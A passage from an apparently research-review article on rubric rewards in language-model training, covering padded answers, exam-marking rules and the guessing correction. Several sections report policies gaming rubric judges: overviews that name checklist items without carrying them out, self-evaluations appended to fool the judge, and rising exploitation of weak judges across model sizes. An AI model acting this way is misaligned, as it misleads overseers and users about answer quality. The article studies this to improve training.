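Mahmoud and colleagues link these smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That could explain the rubric-based results, but not the smaller growth in length or the milder drop in rubric-free ratings, because the policy trained only on RubricHub and HealthBench's rubrics had no influence on what it wrote. The untrained model's answers were about equally long on both sets of prompts. A simpler explanation is that the tendency to write more carried over only partly to unfamiliar conversations.

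### Reasons for caution

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on why the answers got worse is correlational. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't remove trends that all prompts share. Coverage, length and claims all rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over eight checkpoints will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. A direct test would train policies on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to absence-based criteria.

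The researchers ran each setting only once, so their error margins reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between runs.

The instructions for rubric-free judging may also have biased the result. Judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That comparison closely matches how the trained model's answers differ from the untrained model's, so some of the 78.4 percent may come from judges following that instruction. The standard is reasonable for medical advice, but another prompt might have produced a smaller majority.

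No human compared the whole answers. The expert check covered individual criteria, where a grader decides whether a particular point is present. It doesn't show that doctors or patients would weigh completeness against length as the panel did.

### A second study and a rival explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses some of these concerns. It trained two newer policies, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, three times each, and used different judges and a different rubric-free prompt. Qwen3-4B's medical answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Ryu and colleagues also saw medical answers lengthen under a standard coverage reward, from 2,432 characters to 9,195, though they reused the rubric-free prompt from Mahmoud's team.

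Coverage also rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. On HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, the smaller policy improved from 26.6 to 32.1. The researchers also scored its "appropriateness", using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

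The rubric-free results varied by subject. In medicine, two judge models preferred the untrained policy in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs where they chose a clear winner. The first figure had a standard deviation of 13 points across training runs, so a single run is weak evidence. In creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, one judge preferred the untrained policy in 1 percent of decided pairs and the other in 90 percent. The researchers found that the first judge treated the added completeness as worth the length, while the second did not.

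The study also proposes a different cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the practice of adding up separate criteria. The researchers tested this by changing one part of the training at a time and measuring appropriateness:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 3,000 |
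| Standard weighted sum | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, credited only in complete groups | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for staying on topic | 34.2 | 10,600 |

Cutting the length by 42 percent barely helped. Changing how the reward was calculated from the criteria helped more, even though the answers stayed more than three times as long as the untrained policy's. So length doesn't seem to make these answers inappropriate. A policy with less space can still fill it with easy points and miss the main decision.

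But the weighted sum explains only part of the loss, because the two alternatives that kept the original criteria recovered about a third of the 28-point drop. The last row supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. It keeps the sum and adds one criterion that the rubrics lacked, which is that the answer should address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This change recovered almost as much. The researchers caution that the new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was likely. They also added it to their own reward, which groups and rewrites the criteria, and the combination reached 43.1. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, but together they leave a substantial loss unexplained.

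### Earlier signs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan and colleagues, reported related behavior before anyone measured it in this detail. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on checklists for 130,000 user instructions. Instead of using GRPO, they had a judge score pairs of answers against the checklist and trained the model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair. In initial experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote only a high-level overview of the response, which can mention every checklist item without carrying any of them out.

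The team responded by adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, an answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context.

The model trained with this requirement improved on general tests, but corrections for length and style changed the gains in opposite directions. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate rose by 2.7 points, or by 0.9 after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it rose by 3.3 points, or by 5.6 after a correction for style. One requirement of this kind may therefore prevent the most obvious abuse, but a model could still gain from writing more.

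In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using rubrics and a judge that they had trained for the task. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the Meta team saw models produce a different kind of extra text, verbose self-evaluations that fooled the judge. For example, an answer might end with a paragraph explaining how well it has met every instruction. Such text covers no new point and adds nothing for the user, so it earns credit only if the judge accepts the answer's description of itself.

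He and colleagues added criteria against such tricks to the reward. The full method, which also included the specially trained judge, raised the model's score on their own test by 6.7 percentage points. The self-evaluations work by misleading the judge, so a judge that is harder to mislead could also remove the incentive to include them.

The same training algorithm can favor very short or very long answers, depending on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final result, but grew without limit under the rubric-based method once the researchers removed its length penalty.

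### Larger models

Most of these measurements come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A larger model might have learned more of the facts that rubrics require and so have less need to list loosely related ones, but it might also be better at finding whatever the judge rewards.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge medical run with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. But at all three sizes, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers tested the larger policies only for this kind of exploitation, not for length or rubric-free quality.

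Other comparisons cover a narrower range of model sizes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 28 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy and by 33 points for the 8-billion one. *Rubric Dropout* trained policies of three sizes with a weak judge and used a stronger judge to test them on new medical and science questions. For all three sizes, the stronger judge's score rose and then fell. On science questions, the average score late in training was 16 points below its peak for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 22 for the 4-billion one and 17 for the 8-billion one.

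These results give no sign that the problem fades as models grow, at least up to 32 billion parameters for judge exploitation and 8 billion for appropriateness. Llama 4 Maverick is much larger than any of these models, so the self-evaluations reported in Meta's work suggest that larger policies also learn to exploit rubric judges. They don't show how much longer the answers of larger policies become or whether readers would like them less.

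### Length bias before rubrics

Longer answers were a known side effect of training before rubrics became common. If the people who compare answers to train a reward model tend to pick the longer one, perhaps because it is usually more informative, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself. The policy can then raise its score by writing more, even when the added text is useless. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites several 2024 studies of this bias, including one by Singhal and colleagues on how length correlates with reward in training from human feedback.

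Rubric rewards can lengthen answers even when neither the criteria nor the judge favors length, because each added point might match an item. But they don't reward all extra text. In the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding text that named only the general topic did not raise the reward, whereas a reward model that simply favored length would have scored that addition higher too.

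## Telling useful thoroughness from padding

Some of what rubric training adds to an answer is useful. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, rated completeness rose even though the overall rating fell. However, neither length nor the rubric score distinguishes the useful additions from the rest.

A better test is whether leaving a point out would make the answer worse for the person who asked. Points that pass this test make an answer usefully thorough, and anything else is padding, even if it is true and on topic. Rubrics are meant to list what readers need, so they often agree with this test. The two differ when a policy includes a point only because a rubric might reward it.

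The writer rarely knows exactly who is asking, so they have to judge a sentence by its average benefit across likely readers. A sentence is worth including if the chance that the reader needs it, multiplied by how much it would help them, outweighs the reading time and distraction it adds. This resembles the expected-gain formula, with the reader's benefit in place of the criterion's weight. A warning that matters to one reader in a hundred can belong if it might save that reader's life, while a fact that mildly interests one reader in ten probably doesn't.

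### A question about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old writes, "I've had a heavy, tight feeling in my chest for 20 minutes, and now my left arm aches. What should I do?" A brief answer would be "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack." A thorough answer might add the first three sentences below, and an exhaustive one might add all eight.

| Added sentence | Would this reader be worse off without it? |
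|---|---|
| "Don't drive yourself to hospital." | Yes. Someone who collapses at the wheel may kill themselves or others. |
| "Sit down, and unlock the front door if you can do so easily." | Yes. Rest reduces the strain on the heart, and the crew may need to get in. |
| "If the call handler suggests aspirin, mention any allergy or blood thinners." | Yes. It applies to few readers but could prevent serious harm. |
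| "Chest pain can also come from acid reflux, a strained muscle or a panic attack." | No. It is true, but it offers a frightened person a reason to wait. |
| "An antacid may help if the cause is reflux." | No. The reader might try one before calling. |
| "The hospital will probably record your heart's electrical activity and test your blood." | Probably not. It may reassure some people, but it can wait. |
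| "Giving up smoking lowers the risk of heart disease." | No. This is good advice for another day. |
| "Talk to your doctor about any health concerns." | No. It weakens the instruction to call an ambulance. |

A rubric about chest pain could plausibly have an item for each of these sentences. A coverage reward would then credit both the list of other causes and the advice not to drive. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots often answered health questions with a list of possible explanations ranked by likelihood, whereas physicians often began by asking questions.

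The case for brevity is easy to make in an emergency. If the reader had instead written that one spot on their ribs had hurt when pressed since they moved a sofa, the sentence about other causes of chest pain would be useful, along with the signs that should send them to hospital. A medical student asking what can cause chest pain would need a much longer list. Whether a sentence is padding depends on what the reader needs, so no list of banned phrases can identify padding.

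### Why longer answers can score higher without a length bias

A judge that tends to give longer answers higher scores isn't necessarily rewarding padding, as Lin (2026) shows in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against rubrics, which included the official answer where the examining board had published one.

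Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. Lin measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the answers by length and by score gives the same order. The median across questions was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. But the Claude answers, at about 520 characters, were 2.3 times as long as the Luna answers and scored about the same on average (0.868 for Claude and 0.875 for Luna).

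Invented scores for one question show how both results can hold:

| Writer | Lengths of three answers (characters) | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 200, 230, 260 | 0.80, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.883 |
| Wordy | 480, 520, 560 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.883 |

The rank correlation between length and score across all six answers is 0.66, even though the wordy writer scores no higher on average despite writing twice as much. Each writer's longer answers score higher because they make more of the required points. The wordy writer uses more characters per point.

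Lin explains the real data the same way, arguing that within a question, an answer that covers more criteria tends to be both longer and better. A judge that rewarded only coverage would therefore still produce a positive correlation between length and score. Across writing styles, which change length but not coverage, the correlation disappeared. The best and worst of the six sets of answers, with average scores of 0.934 and 0.790, both came from Luna and were nearly the same length.

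The same caution applies to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examined medical answers. Among answers to the same question graded by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The analysis controlled for the model that wrote each answer and the order of presentation, but a longer answer from the same model may still contain more of what the question needs. A direct test of length bias would lengthen answers without adding new content and check whether their scores rise.

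Lin's nearly equal averages don't rule out a length bias either. If the Claude answers covered slightly less, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference. The comparison also involves only two model families, and no human marked the answers. When Lin removed the criteria and official answers from 12 of the questions, the judges agreed less and gave scores 0.074 higher. Judges working from vaguer instructions might therefore treat length differently.

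### Similar coverage with less text

If a different training method produces the same coverage with less text, much of the extra text in the longer answers was probably padding. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison. Its method uses two copies of one model. The "student" is given only the question and writes an answer. The "teacher", whose parameters stay fixed, is given the question and the rubric, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

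No judge scores the answers during training, so the student earns no reward for adding points that might match an item. The teacher can see which points count, so it should be less likely to favor others.

The researchers compared this self-distillation method with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation reached peak quality at roughly half the answer length. After medical training, its best version met 37.0 percent of the weighted criteria on RubricHub questions, compared with 35.5 percent for GRPO. Across the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the best GRPO versions wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as self-distillation's.

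The longer answers were also less accurate. The researchers had GPT-5.4 extract and check the factual claims in answers to 300 HealthBench questions. Under GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model went from about 16 claims per answer to 38, and the share of false claims rose from 30.5 to 45.1 percent. Under self-distillation, it reached about 26 claims, with 35.1 percent false. These rates are high partly because GPT-5.4 counted oversimplified claims and missing caveats as errors. It also checked the claims without looking anything up. But it applied the same standard to both methods, so the comparison is more informative than the rates.

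But some of GRPO's extra text may have been useful. The same model scored 32.9 on HealthBench with GRPO and 30.1 with self-distillation. With a stronger training judge, GRPO also scored higher on science questions, 39.2 to 35.9, again with longer answers. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

The length advantage also depended on the model. On Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning first, self-distillation didn't consistently produce shorter responses. In science, GRPO's responses became shorter than the original model's, while self-distillation's became longer and scored higher. Because added text can be useful, the comparison has to include quality as well as length.

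### Removing a sentence

The most direct test for padding is to delete a sentence and see what the reader loses. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as a request for a capital city or a one-line command. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal answer from which nothing could be removed without making it wrong or unclear, and counted how many more characters each of 76 models used. The median excess varied about tenfold across models.

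When reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer, the researchers revised or dropped the prompt. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it leaves out questions like the one about chest pain, where people could reasonably disagree about whether to mention the hospital tests.

Experts can often agree when they judge one specific action at a time. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, three physicians rated how appropriate it was and how much harm could come from taking or omitting it. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, their ratings fell within three adjacent points on a nine-point scale 95.5 percent of the time. This is close to a removal test, except that the physicians judged medical actions rather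 than sentences.

The removal test can fail when an answer repeats itself. If two sentences both say to call an ambulance, either one can be deleted without loss, but deleting both removes advice that could save a life. A tester therefore has to delete one sentence at a time and reassess the rest after each deletion. The result also depends on how the tester measures loss. Ryu and colleagues could remove about 40 percent of the sentences from a set of answers with almost no drop in rubric coverage, but coverage isn't the same as value to a reader.

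The test can also miss the combined effect of many small additions. Each of 50 minor tips might be slightly useful, so someone checking them one at a time might keep them all, even though together they can hide the one instruction that matters.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Another test is to compare answers of about the same length. If a model's answers win only when they are longer, the advantage comes from the extra length or from what the model adds with it. Testers can request a set number of words, as Wu and colleagues did in the NOHARM study, which used answers of either 200 or 500 words. They can also adjust scores for length. OpenAI's adjustment, for example, lowers the score for text beyond a reference length, and is meant to make answers of different lengths comparable.

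Comparing answers of equal length shows which one uses the space better, but it can't show how long the answer should be. Two 500-word replies to the chest pain question could be equally padded. A strict limit can also remove useful points and leave the padding, which may be why halving the response limit barely helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

If useful detail makes answers longer, statistical controls for length may also remove part of the benefit of that detail, along with any bias. An effect of zero after such a correction therefore doesn't show that readers are indifferent to detail.

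### Asking the intended readers

The people who use an answer know things about their needs that a rubric writer may not. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) had 189 weight-loss surgery patients in Germany rate replies to real questions. Physicians' replies averaged 2.4 and GPT-4o's 3.4 on a length scale from 1 (far too short) through 3 (ideal) to 5 (far too long). Patients preferred GPT-4o's replies in 64.9 percent of comparisons and the physicians' in 18.5 percent.

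The physicians' replies averaged about 260 characters and GPT-4o's about 610. Linear interpolation between the two ratings would put the ideal length near 470 characters. This is a crude estimate from one set of patients, but it is less than a tenth of the 5,778 characters that Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy averaged after training. Patients' preference for GPT-4o over terse doctors therefore gives little support to answers that long.

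Other studies suggest that patients like more detail than doctors usually provide, up to a point. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients praised ChatGPT's detailed explanations, and some found the websites superficial. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients often appreciated thorough explanations, but it warns that wordy ones can overwhelm some people. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT with shorter answers, a median of 77 words compared with 186.

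Clinicians who write for patients often cut AI drafts. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising GPT-4o drafts. In the drafts they changed, the surgeons made 63 deletions and 43 additions, and one said that "shorter, to-the-point answers are definitely better." They removed almost every closing line that told the patient to consult a doctor. One surgeon deleted a remark that drugs used during surgery might cause drowsiness, and another added advice to avoid sunlight and dust.

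But when the surgeons rated one another's answers without knowing how each had been produced, they gave answers written from scratch lower marks for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers based on drafts. Those written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 to 352 for the others. The ratings don't show that length itself helped, because the drafts may have supplied facts that a busy surgeon forgot or didn't bother to type. Still, a surgeon who prefers short answers can write one that colleagues find incomplete.

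Clinicians asking questions for their own work may want much more text. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 choices that clinicians made between pairs of AI answers to their own questions. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. After the researchers accounted for each answer's model and formatting, length no longer predicted the choice, but bold text and lists did. In the 153 cases where clinicians gave a reason, the most common were depth and detail (about a third) and accuracy (about a fifth).

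Readers can also overlook what an answer gets wrong or leaves out. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of their choices than the accuracy and harmlessness ratings did. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from last in preference, failed in 6.8 percent. The models didn't all face the same cases, so we can't use these rates to rank their safety. But the rates suggest that even expert readers' preferences are a poor substitute for checking whether an answer is safe.

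### When a short answer leaves out a warning

One objection to cutting answers is that experts value completeness and a missing warning can do more harm than ten unnecessary sentences. There is good evidence for this concern. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of severe errors across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. One of GPT-4o's replies in the weight-loss surgery study was potentially dangerous because it lacked critical information.

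*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a model states separately from the harm from what it leaves out, and the two scores rank models differently. A score that counted only harmful statements could favor an answer that avoided them by giving almost no advice.

Under the reader-based standard, a vital warning stays in because deleting it would make the answer worse. Asking for longer answers in general protects such warnings less reliably. In the cataract study, a patient asked about taking blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, and one surgeon replied with a single sentence telling the patient to follow the doctor's instructions. The reply was short, but it was all padding and didn't answer the question. The very long reply about a baby's fever in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also failed its reader.

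The NOHARM results support this distinction between completeness and length. Adding a penalty for answers longer than the experts' longest reference hardly changed the ranking of models, so the models that covered more of the necessary actions didn't rank higher just because their answers were longer. The study's grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, so some of the recorded omissions would matter less to a physician who could fill the gap.

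Expanding a short reply can introduce errors. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) examined models that rewrote physicians' messages to sound more empathetic. When the original had fewer than 200 characters, the rewrites contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts on average, depending on the model. For one Mistral model, factual precision was 0.65 on short messages and 0.88 on long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. Extra detail was therefore not always harmful, but most of the models invented more when the original was short.

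Readers can also miss a good recommendation that is in the answer. In a trial with 101 physicians, the NOHARM researchers found that those using an AI assistant often left its appropriate suggestions out of their own plans. The trial doesn't show that length was the reason, but it does show that people don't always act on a suggestion they are given. When a writer can't tell whether a serious warning applies, it is usually safer to include it briefly near the top, where the reader is most likely to see it.

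## How exams treat answers that list too much or contradict themselves

School examiners mark with lists much like the rubrics used in model training. A science mark scheme lists the points to look for, and the examiner gives a mark for each one in the answer. An unsure candidate therefore has the same reason as a model in training to write down every possibility, and exam boards have adopted rules to stop candidates from gaining marks this way. The rules differ enough that the same answer can earn full marks from one board and none from another.

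### Rules for surplus answers

AQA, one of the largest exam boards in England, uses what teachers call the list rule when a question asks for a set number of answers and the candidate gives more. AQA's *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019), a booklet on science exams for 16-year-olds, sums up the rule as "right + wrong = wrong". Each error cancels a correct answer, and a candidate with as many errors as there are marks available gets no marks. For a question that asks for two planets, "Neptune, Mars, Moon" earns 1 mark and "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon" earns 0. The same rule appears in AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2024) for a combined science exam.

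The list rule penalizes errors rather than length, so some surplus remarks are harmless. If a question asks for the pH of an acid, a candidate who writes "red, 5" gets the mark, because AQA neither rewards nor penalizes "red". "Green, 5" and "red, 8" both get nothing. Mark schemes use two labels for this distinction. "Ignore" means that a remark does not affect the mark, while "do not accept" means that a wrong answer loses the mark even if the right answer is next to it.

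Under this rule, a third answer to a two-mark question never raises the mark. If the first two answers are right, a correct third leaves the mark at 2 and a wrong third cuts it to 1. If only one of the first two is right, a wrong third cuts the mark to 0, and a correct third leaves it at 1 because the earlier error now cancels it.

OCR, another English board, instead tells examiners in its biology *Mark Scheme for June 2022* (2022) to mark only the required number of short answers, from left to right and line by line. The stated reason is that a candidate who writes more is probably trying to "hedge their bets" rather than choosing the most relevant answers. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada has a similar rule for its thoracic surgery exam. If a question asks for three answers and the candidate gives five, examiners mark the first three and deduct nothing for wrong ones.

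The Welsh exam board WJEC deducts marks for surplus answers. In its *Understanding assessment instructions (rubric)*, where "rubric" means the instructions to candidates, a question asks for three ticks in a list of nine statements. A candidate who ticks all three correct statements and one wrong one gets 3 − 1 = 2 marks. Ticking all nine would give 3 − 6 = −3, which WJEC raises to zero.

The deduction applies even if the extra answer is correct, but a correct extra also earns a mark, so the two balance. WJEC gives the example of a candidate who must name three prime numbers between 1 and 10 and writes all four, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The result is 4 − 1 = 3, which is full marks. In general, suppose a question requires N answers and a candidate gives at least that many, with R right and E wrong. The mark is

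R − (R + E − N) = N − E

as long as this isn't negative. An extra right answer changes nothing, and an extra wrong one costs a mark.

WJEC deducts marks from written answers only when there are few possible answers, as with the prime numbers. When many answers could be right, examiners credit the correct ones up to the maximum and ignore the rest. This has the same weakness as a rubric reward without penalties, because students lose no marks by adding wrong answers.

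### Four reasons where the question asks for two

Suppose candidates must give two reasons why a city is often warmer than the countryside around it, and one candidate gives four. The candidate correctly writes that concrete and tarmac store heat and release it at night, and that a city has fewer plants to cool the air through evaporation. The candidate also writes, incorrectly, that cities lie nearer the equator and that city air contains no water vapor.

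This is an open question, so WJEC would not deduct marks. The table also shows the marks WJEC would award for the same pattern of right and wrong answers on a question with few possible answers.

| Rule | Marks if the right reasons come first | Marks if the wrong reasons come first | Best approach for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA: errors cancel right answers | 0 | 0 | Give the two surest reasons and stop |
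| OCR: only the first two count | 2 | 0 | Put the two surest reasons first |
| WJEC, few possible answers: each extra costs a mark | 0 | 0 | Give the two surest reasons and stop |
| WJEC, many possible answers: extras are free | 2 | 2 | Write down every plausible reason |

A candidate doesn't know which reasons are right, so it is more useful to compare average marks. Suppose two of the reasons each have an 80 percent chance of being right and the other two each have a 30 percent chance, all independently. Giving only the two likelier reasons earns 1.6 marks on average under every rule. Giving all four, with the likelier ones first, raises the average to 1.79 if right extras are credited and wrong ones ignored, and leaves it at 1.6 under OCR's rule. Under AQA's rule or WJEC's deduction, the average falls to 0.41.

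Some candidates are told about these incentives. In the revision guide *Questions with Specific Instructions (AQA A Level Biology)*, Brindle advises students to write only their best answers and resist adding more "just in case".

The boards are much more lenient about surplus essays. If a candidate must answer one of two optional questions and answers both, OCR and WJEC mark both and count the higher mark. OCR reasons that the candidate is already at a disadvantage from spending exam time on the extra answer. Limited space also discourages surplus writing. AQA's *Supporting ITT* (2024), a guide for trainee teachers, explains that the answer lines provided are the most space a candidate should need, and warns that filling them all can lead to contradictions and errors. A policy has no comparable incentive to be brief unless the reward penalises length or the response limit is tight.

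### Answers that contradict themselves

A rule against contradictions doesn't depend on how many answers the question requires. The International Baccalaureate, which runs an international school-leaving diploma, mostly follows the same principle as a rubric reward. In *Biology Higher and Standard level Specimen papers 1A, 1B and 2* (2023), it tells examiners to "mark positively", giving credit for what is right rather than penalizing what is wrong, but not to award a mark where an answer contradicts itself. Notes on individual questions can be stricter. For one question in the *Biology paper 2 HL markscheme*, it tells examiners to mark only the first answer.

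The College Board runs the American Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which can earn school students university credit. Under its *AP Psychology Scoring Guidelines Set 1* (2025), wrong information doesn't affect the score unless it directly contradicts right information that would have earned the point. Their example is a student who describes proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt newer ones, as interference from both older and newer information. The student doesn't get the point.

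This rule does little to discourage exhaustive lists, because a false statement may not contradict a true one. Brindle gives the example of a student asked for three differences between DNA and tRNA, a molecule that helps cells build proteins. The student gives three correct differences and adds, falsely, that tRNA has no hydrogen bonds. AQA's list rule reduces the mark from 3 to 2. A rule that penalized only contradictions would leave the mark at 3, because the false statement doesn't conflict with the other three.

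The College Board has other ways to discourage lists. Its 2024 psychology guidelines add that, in certain cases, a correct answer among several wrong ones about the same concept earns no points. The directions in its *AP Environmental Science 2025 Free-Response Questions* (2025) tell candidates not to give more examples than the question calls for. Carolina Biological's *AP® Free-Response Questions* goes further, advising students that graders read only the first two reasons when a question asks for two. Carolina Biological is an education supplier, so its advice is weaker evidence of how graders work.

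Students can also lose marks for contradicting themselves in longer answers. In one example from AQA's *Exploring common misunderstandings in GCSE science* (2023), a student correctly refers to the transfer of electrons but loses the credit by adding that something "repels protons". AQA examiners mark extended answers on overall quality and ignore irrelevant points, but they can give full marks only if no incorrect statement contradicts a correct one.

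Exams treat two-sided answers differently because both sides can be true. One AP psychology question asks how far a study's results apply to other people. A student may answer that the results are generalizable in some ways and not in others, but must give evidence for both claims. AQA's 2023 booklet shows an answer to an "evaluate" question that gives well-linked reasons on each side but misses full marks because it never reaches a judgement. The booklet does allow candidates to leave open which option is better. Both boards therefore accept a balanced answer if the candidate supports or weighs the two sides.

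In the laptop example, asserting both verdicts earns 5 points, while asserting only the likelier one averages 3. A rule that voids contradictory answers would cut the score for asserting both to 0. A rule that counts only the first answer would cut it to an average of 3, if the likelier verdict comes first. This second rule removes the reward for contradiction but gives the policy no incentive to leave out the second verdict.

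### The correction for guessing

Multiple-choice tests have an older and more mathematical remedy. Suppose each question has k options, and a candidate knows some answers and guesses blindly on G other questions. On average, G ÷ k of the guesses will be right and G(k − 1) ÷ k will be wrong. For every wrong answer, there are therefore 1 ÷ (k − 1) lucky right ones. An examiner can't tell which right answers were lucky, but can estimate how many there were from the number of wrong answers and subtract them:

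S = R − W ÷ (k − 1)

Here R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers and S is the corrected score. Blank answers count as neither right nor wrong.

Suppose a candidate takes a test of 60 questions with five options each, knows 40 answers and guesses the other 20. Four guesses should be right and 16 wrong, giving 44 right answers. The corrected score is 44 − 16 ÷ 4 = 40, the number the candidate knew.

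The formula amounts to a small penalty for each wrong answer. A blind guess gains 1 point with probability 1/k and loses 1 ÷ (k − 1) points with probability (k − 1)/k. Its average value is

1/k − [(k − 1)/k] × [1 ÷ (k − 1)] = 1/k − 1/k = 0

so guessing blindly is worth the same on average as leaving a blank.

Often a candidate knows enough to rule out some options. If p is the probability that the chosen answer is right, the average gain is

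p − (1 − p) ÷ (k − 1) = (kp − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The average gain from a guess is positive whenever p, the chance of guessing correctly, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of options. With five options, ruling out two wrong ones raises p from 1/5 to 1/3, and a guess then gains 1/6 of a point on average. The correction therefore removes the average gain from blind guessing but leaves some reward for partial knowledge.

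The penalty is also mild. With five options, answering still raises the expected score at any confidence above 20 percent. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' formula, in which a confidence threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 0.25 points.

### Why the SAT and AP exams stopped deducting marks

The correction can improve a test's reliability only if it changes what candidates do. If everyone answers all n questions, W equals n − R, and the formula becomes

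S = (kR − n) ÷ (k − 1)

This is the number of right answers, rescaled and shifted by a constant, so every candidate keeps the same rank and the scores are exactly as reliable as before.

When a model is trained with GRPO on questions with one right answer, deducting a quarter point for errors leaves the advantages unchanged if every sampled answer contains a guess. The deduction matters only when some of the sampled answers contain no guess.

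If the penalty leads candidates to leave blanks instead of guessing, it removes some luck from the scores. In the 60-question example, the number of right answers from 20 blind guesses has a standard deviation of about 1.8. But the scores then also depend on how willing each candidate is to take a risk. Suppose two candidates with the same knowledge can each rule out two of the five options on 20 questions. If one guesses on all 20 and the other leaves them blank, the first scores 3.3 points more on average, only because they were more willing to guess.

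Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, use this kind of reasoning to argue against the correction. They point out that leaving a blank never gives a candidate a higher expected score than guessing, yet the usual instructions discourage guessing. They prefer to count only right answers, partly because scores then depend less on each candidate's attitude to risk.

Experimental evidence suggests that this attitude differs between groups. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Baldiga gave people practice questions from an SAT history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but with a penalty, women answered significantly fewer than men. Baldiga found no difference in their knowledge of the material or their confidence, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

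In *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found a similar pattern in a real exam. After Chile removed penalties for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam, a large gap between women and men in skipped questions shrank. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates. A national exam is better evidence about high-stakes behavior than a laboratory test, though other things can change between exam years.

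The College Board ended the quarter-point deduction on the SAT, its university admissions test, in 2016. It said the change was meant to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. According to the Wikipedia article *AP Psychology*, the AP exams had already dropped deductions in May 2011, and the number of points needed for a given grade rose slightly. The AP multiple-choice score is now the number of correct answers, according to the College Board's *How are AP Exams scored?*

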